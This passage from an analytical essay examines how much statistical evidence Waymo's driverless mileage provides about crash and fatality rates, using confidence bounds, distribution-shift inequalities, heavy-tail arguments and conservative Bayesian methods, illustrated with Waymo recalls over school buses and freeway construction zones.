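| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Human rate |
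|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | 64 | 128 | 158 | 406 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | 29 | 36 | 161 |
| Any injury | about 183 | 67 | 76 | 377 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 21 |
| Fatal, if there were none | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Fatal, if there were two | 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

If the rate in the IIHS study had held for all 271.3 million miles, the upper bound for police-reportable crashes would be about 140. Waymo has driven enough miles to show low rates of crashes and injuries, because the upper bounds are far below the human rates. More driving would only refine the bounds.

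The human rate for fatal crashes is higher than the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles because it counts vehicles, to match Waymo's count of how often one of its cars is in a crash. Counting vehicles makes a large difference, since the 5.9 million crashes that American police recorded in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, on ordinary streets in these cities. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average and none a third of the time, so Waymo's record of no fatal crashes in the IIHS study is weak evidence about deaths.

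Waymo publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. If there had been no fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, or half the human rate. But there were at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a car going about 95 mph hit a group of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, killing one person, according to the incident-tracking website Humanoid Liability. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot. A second vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Boing Boing (2025). A later death, in Dallas in August 2026, falls outside the period and the five areas. A car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit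 by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

With two fatal crashes, the upper bound of 2.3 is just above the human rate. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance, and would have had two or fewer by chance about 6% of the time. This suggests that Waymo's cars get into fewer fatal crashes, but the evidence falls just short of the usual 95% standard. The Waymo doesn't appear to have been at fault in either crash. One could count only the deaths that a car causes, but then the human rate would have to be counted the same way, which isn't easy with police data.

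The 95% reduction in serious crashes also makes a lower death rate likely. But calculating the death rate from it requires assuming that the same share of serious crashes is fatal for Waymo as for human drivers. That share is roughly one in ten for human drivers, going by the two benchmarks in the table. It may be two in three for Waymo, if both deaths are among its three serious crashes, as its criteria suggest. Three crashes are too few to estimate a share from, so the assumption remains untested. Waymo also points to a simulation study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver, though these results depend on the simulator.

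### Disputes over the human benchmark

Streetsblog USA considers the average human driver far too low a bar, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo uses a model of an attentive, sober driver to test how well its cars avoid collisions, but neither Waymo nor the regulators have a crash rate for such a driver.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If the same shares applied to injury crashes and never overlapped, removing those crashes but keeping the miles those drivers drove would cut the human injury rate to 47% of its present value. Waymo's rate would still be 62% lower than that. Waymo therefore probably has a lower injury rate than careful drivers too, though by a smaller margin.

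Waymo's cars are newer than most people's, but this explains very little of its low rate of injury claims. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested this using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of cars and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

A better objection is that some robotaxis are empty when they crash, so fewer people can be injured, however well the car drives. Nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, and 81% of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was inside. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82%. This reply is fairly convincing, though an empty car on its way to a pickup may also take easier roads than a car with a passenger.

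Differences in roads are the hardest to correct for. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo probably drives more on slow streets, which have fewer deaths. 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human crashes, which may mean that Waymo drives more at night, when human crash rates are higher. Adjusting for either factor requires knowing how many miles people drive at each speed limit and hour. Both comparisons leave out freeways, so they don't cover the work-zone incidents behind California's freeway ban.

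### Miles driven after the decision to deploy

Regulators and developers have to decide whether a car is safe enough before most of this evidence exists. In 2020, the year Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, it drove 74,000 driverless miles there. Even with no crashes, that distance would only put an upper bound on the crash rate of about 40 per million miles, ten times the human rate in the IIHS study. Waymo had driven many more miles by then, but with a safety driver on board. A developer can reduce the miles it needs by using earlier evidence, if that evidence is sound. Waymo describes its crash record as a check after deployment and says it relies on its safety case when deciding whether to release a version.

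The record also covers much more than a learned policy. It includes the effects of the onboard checking layer and of remote staff, who can give the cars information in confusing situations. Waymo also pools the miles of all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few for each. In a guarantee based on this record, π therefore stands for the cars and their support staff as they changed over several years. We can't work out from the record how safe the network would be alone.

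The comparison leaves out some failures. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The company counts only crashes in which its car makes contact, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. Nothing touched the Waymo, so this crash would not have counted even on an ordinary street.

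Many of the crashes that do count depend mainly on other drivers. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and the reviewers found the fault mixed or unclear in only four. If a new driving policy doubled those four, the total would rise from 78 to 82. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about nine, so the fleet's crash rate would be almost no evidence that the policy had become worse.

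## What happens to the evidence when software, roads or traffic change

The calculations so far assume that every mile is a new draw from the same distribution D, that the same policy π drives it, and that every failure is recorded. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use the same model in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They consider it an acceptable approximation in many practical cases but say it may not hold. It fails for robotaxis in several ways, and Waymo's recall filings from 2025 and 2026 contain examples of most of them.

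### Shared faults and changed roads

Thousands of robotaxis run the same software, so if one car mishandles a situation, the next one to arrive probably will too. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. These 13 events, listed in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), fell on three days in a 38-day period. If they had been independent, the chance of seven or more falling on the same day would have been about one in two million.

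The rule of three gives a weaker bound on failures when they occur in groups. A fleet with 275 million failure-free miles can still rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above 1.09 groups of failures per 100 million miles. But if a fault typically affects seven cars before anyone intervenes, the bound on individual failures is seven times higher, at 7.6 per 100 million miles. Nobody knows the typical size of a group until several have occurred. The cars also share their remote staff, and Koopman warns in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a power cut could leave many cars needing help at once.

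Roadworks violate a second assumption, that conditions stay fixed. A fleet may have driven a stretch of freeway thousands of times, but a tester learns little from those miles about how it will drive on the night a lane closes. Weather can change a road just as quickly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

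Expanding to a new city changes many driving conditions at once. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 American cities, but the company's published crash rates come from five areas. None of the five gets much snow, so those rates provide almost no evidence about driving on ice. Evidence for each city also builds up slowly. The IIHS figure for Austin, for example, was based on two crashes.

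Training data can have the same gaps as test data. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

The clearest case of a changed policy began on 20 August 2025, when Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars had passed 100 million miles the month before, according to NHTSA. They already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on, although the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the fault to this release, so more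 miles on the earlier software would not have revealed it.

The miles driven on the current release alone are too few to show that its fatal-crash rate is as low as that of human drivers. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported that autumn, a release that did all the fleet's driving for the eleven weeks from 20 August to 5 November, when the fix began to go out, would have covered 22 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 14 per 100 million miles. That is six times the rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles that Teoh and colleagues found for human-driven vehicles in Waymo's cities, and more than twelve times the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Zhao, Robu and colleagues add in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that a redesign after a fatal crash could make the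 earlier fatality data obsolete.

The best argument for pooling evidence across software versions is that a simple, unchanging safety subsystem may catch most of the learned policy's mistakes, keeping the overall failure rate roughly constant. Zhao and colleagues offer this as a first approximation, but note that a new learned policy makes different mistakes for the subsystem to catch. The school-bus fault is consistent with both the argument and its weakness. Waymo reported that its system for detecting and avoiding people kept working throughout and that no collision occurred, but nothing stopped the cars from driving past the buses.

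Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and every affected car had the fix by 17 November. On 10 December the company recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles and reported 12 citations related to the fault.

The violations continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from the preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The violation was the same as in the autumn, but the cause was different because the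 car had stopped correctly before a person gave it the wrong answer.

Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, quoting The Verge, counts at least 24 violations in Austin since the start of the school year, including at least four after the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Waymo responds that it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

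Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that a query from NHTSA is not a finding. The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is also weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months beforehand, while the fleet has driven for a year since, with more cars. The rate per mile could have fallen considerably even though most incidents came later. To check, NHTSA would need to know how often Waymos met stopped school buses in each period. It seems clear that the fix removed one cause of the violations and left at least one other.

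Six vehicles passed the school bus in the January incident, and people were driving five of them. Those five drivers made separate decisions, whereas in the autumn one software release put the same fault into the whole driverless fleet.

### Missing records and changed behaviour

Many of the violations came to light because Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, expects the known cases to be only a small part of the total, because many buses elsewhere lack them. Even the first case Waymo found had not led to a citation.

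If only a fraction r of failures is recorded, the true rate is 1/r times the recorded rate, and the upper bound after n miles without a recorded failure rises from 3/n to 3/(rn). If one failure in four is recorded, the recorded rate and the 3/n bound are both four times too low. Deaths rarely go unrecorded, so this matters mainly for near misses and traffic violations, which a tester might otherwise use as early warnings. Waymo's crash rates also do not reflect the autumn fault, because it caused no collisions.

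A guarantee also assumes that other people will behave around the car as they did during the test. Suppose a robotaxi hits one in every million pedestrians who step out in front of it. If people learn that robotaxis nearly always stop, and so step out three times as often, the rate of these crashes triples even though the software hasn't changed. Experience with robotaxis could also prevent crashes. Other vehicles often hit Waymos from behind, and drivers who get used to how robotaxis brake may leave more room.

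There is little evidence on how large these effects are. In the January incident, a car behind the Waymo also passed the bus, but a video can't show whether its driver was copying the Waymo. For supervised systems, Zhao and colleagues expect better software to make the human supervisor worse at taking over, because people pay less attention to a system they trust. If so, miles driven with an alert test driver would underestimate the crash rate of the same car with a complacent owner.

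### How far a shift can move a bound

Two standard inequalities limit the damage that a shift can do. Let D be the distribution of conditions in the tests and D′ the distribution on the road, and let p and p′ be the policy's failure probabilities under each. The total variation distance between D and D′ is

d = ½ Σ |D(x) − D′(x)|,

summed over all conditions x. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one event. A failure is such an event, so

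p′ ≤ p + d.

Suppose the target is 10⁻⁸ per mile and tests have shown that p is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹, which takes 600 million failure-free miles. That leaves 5 × 10⁻⁹ for d, so conditions that the tests missed can make up at most one road mile in 200 million. If the tests contained no freeway roadworks and one road mile in a thousand has them, d is at least 0.001, and the bound on p′ is about 100,000 times the target.

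This bound is loose because it allows for a car that crashes in every mile of roadworks. If the failure probability is at most q in the conditions more common on the road than in the tests, the bound improves to p′ ≤ p + dq. With d = 0.001, the target then requires q ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁶, which a company could show with 600,000 failure-free miles in roadworks. The company could seek out those miles, but it can do this only for conditions that someone has thought of.

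The other inequality compares how likely each condition is in the two settings. If no condition is more than c times as likely on the road as in testing, then D′(x) ≤ c·D(x) for every x, and summing over the conditions in which the car fails gives

p′ ≤ c·p.

Suppose it rains in 2% of test miles and 20% of road miles, and nothing else differs. Then c = 10, and a car that fails once in a billion test miles fails at most once in 100 million road miles. The total variation distance is 0.18, so the first inequality would allow a failure in 18% of miles. The ratio bound is far better, but it requires more testing. To guarantee at most one failure in 100 million road miles, the tests must show a rate of 10⁻⁹, which takes 3 billion failure-free miles instead of the 300 million needed if test and road conditions matched. The ratios multiply when conditions are independent. If night driving is also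 twice as common on the road as in the tests, roadworks are five times as common, and all three conditions are independent, c rises to 100. If the tests missed a condition entirely, c is infinite.

Small shifts also reduce the confidence level. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) notes that the more precisely a bound estimates a failure probability, the more sensitive it is to shift. After 300 million failure-free miles, a tester has 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁸ per mile. Suppose, however, that the failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per mile higher on the road than in the tests. A car with a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile on the road would then have a 22% chance of completing the test miles without a failure, so confidence in the bound falls to 78%.

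Neither d nor c can be measured precisely enough to help. One way to estimate d is to train a classifier to distinguish test scenarios from road scenarios. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) proves that a classifier with an accuracy of ½ + γ implies a d of at least 2γ, so 60% accuracy means d is at least 0.2. But this is a lower bound, and a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. A classifier that does no better than chance may have missed a difference that exists. Even with the best possible classifier, detecting a d of 10⁻⁸ from its accuracy would take around 10¹⁶ scenarios.

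A condition that occurs once in 100 million road miles and never in the tests adds 10⁻⁸ to d. A fleet would have to drive 300 million road miles for a 95% chance of observing it directly even once, the same distance needed to test the crash rate itself.

Methods that keep a guarantee valid under shift therefore assume a limit on the shift, including *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023). In one worked example, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) estimates the shift, d, at about 0.129. That may be good enough for a robot that is allowed to fail one time in five, but for a car it would mean that p + d, the bound on the probability of failure, could never be below 12.9%.

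The ratio c is a maximum over all conditions, so it depends on the rarest ones, where testers have the least data. It can also change when the car's own driving alters the traffic around it. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes the same difficulty in power grids, where the controller affects the conditions it will face and nobody knows the ratio in advance. It proposes taking a fresh sample from the actual conditions, which for a car means driving the miles again.

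### The heavy tail

In his heavy-tail argument, Koopman (2018) says that a company may achieve very little by fixing each failure as it turns up if there are many different kinds of failure. He compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One car's surprises come from 100 kinds of situation, and the other's come from 100,000.

If there are K kinds, each occurs at a rate r per mile, and the company permanently fixes each kind the first time it appears, the expected rate of surprises left after n miles is K·r·e^(−rn). Koopman's two cars look like this after a billion miles of testing:

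| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per surprise of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen during testing | Almost certainly all | 1% |
| Risk left after the fixes | 0.005% | 99% |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | 22 billion | 1.01 million |

The second company fixes about a thousand faults, but its risk barely changes. Halving that risk would take 69 billion miles of driving, or more than 300 years at Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026.

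Real surprises are not all equally rare, so the truth presumably lies between the two cases. A company with a good incident log could estimate where by using the Good–Turing estimate, in which the share of surprises that have appeared exactly once is roughly the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. For the second car, that share is about 99%. The result depends on what counts as the same kind. For example, the two school-bus faults look the same in the bus's camera footage, but an engineer would count them as two kinds.

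Koopman thinks there are a huge number of types of driving situation, because ordinary things combine in so many ways. For example, a car should stop and then go at a fixed stop sign even if someone is resting a hand on it, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car must wait until the worker turns it around.

A robotaxi fleet can learn faster than any human driver. When a person drives into a flood, other drivers learn almost nothing from it, but on the day of its flood incident Waymo barred all 3,791 affected cars from higher-speed roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. This advantage doesn't answer the heavy-tail argument, because Koopman's billion miles can be driven by a whole fleet, and his calculation already assumes that every fix reaches every car at once. A larger fleet would drive those miles in fewer years, but it wouldn't reduce the number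 of miles needed.

The reply is stronger if one incident lets engineers fix a whole family of situations. If each fix covers 100 related kinds, the 100,000 kinds behave like 1,000, and a billion miles of testing removes 63% of the risk instead of 1%. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising this way will help but doubts that it will be enough. He has since added that retraining may not even fix the case it targets, citing a failed attempt by Austin's school district to help train Waymos to stop for buses. He suspects that bad behaviour is hard to train out of end-to-end networks, though he calls this speculation.

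Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks supports him so far. The company restricted freeway driving after the April incidents and lifted the restrictions once it had improved how its cars respond to closures. In May, seven cars drove into construction lanes in a single day. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and by 29 June every driverless car had new software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November, and three on 9 November. None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo has now recalled all 4,488 of its cars and is still working on a remedy. Waymo is keeping the cars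 off freeways in the meantime.

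## Combining road miles with earlier evidence

The mileage calculations so far treat the tester as someone who knew nothing about the car before its first mile. By then, a developer does know something from simulation, test tracks, design reviews and earlier versions. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such knowledge with road miles. If a probability distribution F describes the assessor's prior belief about the car's failure probability p, then after k failures in n miles the Bayesian confidence that p is at most ε is

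Pr(p ≤ ε | k, n) = ∫₀^ε xᵏ(1−x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x) / ∫₀¹ xᵏ(1−x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x).

The weight of each possible value x is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the record if x were the true value.

The choice of prior hardly matters when there are many failures, but it matters a lot when there are none. Two common priors, the uniform and the Jeffreys, would give estimates of Waymo's injury-crash rate that differ by half a crash in 183. But suppose a car has had no fatal crashes, and the aim is to show with 95% confidence that it matches the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This takes 275 million miles without a death under the uniform prior, the same as in the classical calculation. It takes only 176 million under the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to very low rates. Statisticians use both priors to express ignorance, but neither describes what anyone believes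 about a car. Someone who actually believed the uniform prior would expect a new car to kill someone every two miles, and would put the chance that it is as safe as a human driver at one in 92 million.

### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues applied to road testing in 2019, needs only a partial prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as a confidence θ that the car's failure rate already meets an engineering goal g, set well below the human rate. Of the infinitely many priors that fit this statement, the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the road test. Anyone who accepts the stated belief is therefore entitled to at least that much confidence.

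For a record without failures, Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ on p = g, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The remaining 1−θ goes on a rate just above ε, because a car that only narrowly misses the target is the unsafe car most likely to produce a clean record. The confidence after n clean miles is then

C = θ(1−g)ⁿ / [θ(1−g)ⁿ + (1−θ)(1−ε)ⁿ].

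This is easier to follow as odds:

C/(1−C) ≈ θ/(1−θ) × e^((ε−g)n).

In the paper's example, ε is the human fatality rate and g is a hundred times lower, so the odds double every 64 million miles without a fatality. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with θ = 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 and needs a little more than one doubling, while an assessor who starts with θ = 0.1 needs more than seven.

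| Prior confidence θ that the car is 100 times safer than humans | Clean miles needed to match the human rate at 95% |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | none |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.1 | 476 million |

Someone who thought the car equally likely to meet or miss the goal would need about the classical figure of 275 million miles. The required mileage is very sensitive to θ at the top of the table, where lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles it. No amount of clean driving can support a claim that the rate is below g, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates that low.

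### After a death

Zhao and colleagues consider a company whose car is involved in a death after a long clean record. The company finds no fault in the design, blames bad luck and asks to continue testing. With a strong prior (θ = 0.9), the distance needed to show that the car matches the human rate rises from 69 million miles to 1.56 billion. The classical requirement rises only from 275 million to about 435 million. The strong prior therefore requires over a billion more miles than the classical method after the death, although it required about 200 million fewer before it.

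This is because the death changes which prior is worst. The probability θ moves from g down to a floor, the lowest rate that current vehicles could reach. Zhao and colleagues set this at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, to allow for events like a tyre failing on a highway. A car at the human rate is 11 million times more likely to kill someone than a car at the floor, and making up for that takes 23 doublings of the odds. The floor made no difference before the death, but now setting it at 10⁻¹² instead would lower the requirement to about 920 million miles.

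Waymo's record of two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles shows how large this effect can be, if we ignore changes in its software. The calculation uses the human rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million vehicle miles, a goal 100 times lower, θ = 0.9 and the same floor. With no fatal crashes over that distance, the confidence that Waymo's cars match human drivers would be 99.97%, but with two it is below one in a hundred billion.

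This verdict on Waymo is absurd because the floor doesn't fit the crashes being counted. In both cases someone else ran into other vehicles, and no driving policy can reduce that risk to 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. If the floor is 10% of the human rate and the goal is 20%, the same record gives 95% confidence. An assessor who counts crashes regardless of fault therefore has to choose a goal and a floor that allow for other people's mistakes.

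### A new version or a new city

Developers would also like to reuse miles from an old version of the software, or from another city. In the extended method, the assessor adds a second belief, a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles and θ is 0.9. If φ is 1, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none. Zhao and colleagues find that it needs about 19 million if φ is 0.99 and about 170 million if φ is 0.8. (They read these from a graph, and their formula gives 177 million for the second.)

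The last figure is strange, because 177 million is far more than the 69 million that the old version needed when it had no predecessor at all. The worst prior explains it. With φ = 0.8 it has three points, and the old version's clean miles change their weights like this:

| Possibility | Before any driving | After 69 million clean miles on the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions meet the goal | 70% | 74% |
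| Both are just worse than human drivers | 10% | 5% |
| The old version is almost perfect, the new one just worse than human drivers | 20% | 21% |

The old miles are good evidence against the second possibility, but they make the third slightly more likely, because an almost perfect old version explains a clean record very well. Only driving the new version can rule out the third possibility. The assessor also starts with less confidence in the new version. They were 90% confident that the old version met the engineering goal, and a 20% chance that the update made things worse reduces that to 70% for the new version in the worst case.

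When φ is 0.8, the 69 million old miles reduce the new version's requirement from 194 million miles to 177 million. When φ is 0.99, they reduce it from 79 million to 19 million. More driving on the old version doesn't help much when φ is 0.8. The requirement reaches its minimum of 161 million after about 360 million clean miles on the old version, then rises again. At Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, about 4 million miles a week, driving 19 million miles takes five weeks. Driving 177 million takes most of a year, much longer than the developer of a learned policy usually waits between updates.

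It's hard to see what would justify 99%. Developers can point to a falling rate of disengagements, which occur when a test driver takes over or the car hands back control. Zhao and colleagues object that a falling rate doesn't mean every update is an improvement, and the trend gives no information about the latest update until that update fails. Test drivers also intervene when nothing is wrong, and miss dangerous moments that happen to end well. Waymo has the longest driverless record, yet its August 2025 release made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

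When the surroundings change, measurements can at least inform the choice of φ. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, and on this basis they set φ at 0.9. With this value, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

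Choosing a φ of 0.9 based on the 14% and 9% figures is still a judgment. The percentages cover only the conditions that someone has classed as difficult, and summer may have others, such as more cyclists. The example's target of one failure in 1,000 scenarios is also modest.

### Failure logs without enough detail

A result that is conservative for one question and set of data may not be conservative for another. Zhao and colleagues show, for instance, that the prior that produces the worst average failure rate for a car gives over-optimistic answers when used to calculate confidence in a bound. In August 2026 Salako and Muhammad found a similar problem with logs that record when a system failed but not how.

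Their example is a safety monitor, a program that checks each planned movement of the car and either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or missing a real danger (a false negative). The assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the two failure probabilities total at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and assumes that neither is below 10⁻¹⁵. As long as the monitor never fails, the missing detail makes no difference.

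Now suppose it makes 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then one mistake. The assessor's confidence returns to 95% after roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions if the log does not record the type of mistake, and after about 10¹³ if it does. A fleet the size of Waymo's 4,488 cars, driving day and night with each car making ten decisions a second, would need less than three days in the first case and about seven years in the second.

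Knowing the type of a mistake always leaves the assessor less confident than not knowing it, whichever type it was. If the log shows a false positive, the most sceptical assessor can suppose that a good monitor's mistakes would almost all be false negatives, so this one probably came from a bad monitor. If it shows a false negative, the assessor can suppose the opposite. No single prior can combine both suppositions, so an assessor who doesn't know the type can't be as sceptical. Salako and Muhammad therefore calculate the confidence separately for every combination of types that could have occurred and use the lowest. If the assessor can't rule out a good monitor that never makes one type of mistake, a single failure of known type reduces confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it.

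These numbers describe a component and are only illustrative, since Salako and Muhammad don't convert them into crashes per mile. But the same difficulty may affect whole cars. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2026) criticises Bayesian predictions that use a single failure rate for all driving. Popov found that, even with a worst-case prior, a single-rate model was not always more cautious than one that distinguishes the car's operating modes.

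Salako and Muhammad also examine the assumption that failures are independent. If the assessor doubts this assumption at all, a growing record without failures at first raises confidence but eventually lowers it towards zero, because a very long one could also mean that conditions stayed easy.

### Deploying in stages

Developers have to decide on deployment before most of the road evidence exists, a problem Koopman and Wagner (2020) call a "cyclic dependency" in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. The usual solution is to start with a small deployment. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that a regulator certifying a new aircraft type needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, rather than in the type's whole service life, and that those months then provide evidence for the next six.

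Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast such a fleet can grow. They replace the bound on a failure rate with a more modest claim, that no accident due to the self-driving software will happen in the next stage. Let P₀ be the prior probability that the software has no dangerous fault at all, and a the chance that faulty software would have survived the driving so far. The chance of an accident in the next stage, if it is k times as long as all past driving, is at most the largest value over a of

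(1−P₀)(a − aᵏ⁺¹) / (P₀ + (1−P₀)a).

Very dangerous software would probably have caused an accident already, and nearly safe software would probably get through the next stage without one, so the worst case lies in between. With P₀ = 0.92 and k = 5, the worst case is software that had a 70% chance of getting this far without an accident, and the risk of an accident in the next stage is just under 5%. Two months without an accident would therefore justify another ten at 95% confidence, for a fleet of fixed size.

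A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time, and the period covered shrinks from k times the time elapsed to √(k+1) − 1 times. For k = 5, a failure-free year covers about the next 17 months. Bishop and colleagues also simulate a factory that quadruples its output after five years. The period covered drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and recovers by year eight.

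This works best for something like a driverless truck in a mine, where a simple, well-tested safety system might have no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues don't expect that of a car on public roads, so they instead assume 80% confidence that it has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. They require 90% confidence that a stage will pass without accidents, which gives k = 3. One test car could drive for a month, and three cars for the month after. But the approximation holds only while the total distance is short, up to about a million kilometres in their example, which Waymo's fleet drives in roughly a day.

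The method also assumes that the software doesn't change between stages, unless the developer can show that the changes don't make it less safe. A single accident removes all the confidence the method has built up. Bishop and colleagues accept this limitation for early trials, where an accident would be alarming anyway, but a large fleet will have accidents even if it is safe enough.

### What could justify 90%?

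All of these savings depend on the prior confidence, θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be as safe as intended. Nobody can know this for a goal of 100 times safer than humans. Confirming that a single car meets that goal would take about 27 billion miles without a death, a hundred times Waymo's total, and supporting a success rate of nine in ten would require at least ten such cars. Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about 20 times lower than the human rate, still well short of 100 times lower.

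Careful development doesn't guarantee reliable software either. Bishop and colleagues point out that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both were conventional programs that engineers could read, unlike a learned policy. For a learned policy, Zhao and colleagues base θ = 0.9 mainly on simple backup systems that don't use machine learning, but Bishop and colleagues doubt that a simple system can recognise every dangerous situation in traffic.

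Simulation could raise θ, but only as far as the assessor trusts the simulator. An assessor who sees a 20% chance that the simulator doesn't reveal a fault serious enough to make the car miss the goal can't set θ above 0.8, however many simulated miles the car completes. Experts can also estimate θ directly. Salako and Muhammad recommend the formal interview methods that nuclear engineers have used, which open the reasoning to inspection and reduce some biases. These methods can't show that an expert's estimate of 90% is right, because that would require a track record of similar predictions about driving policies.

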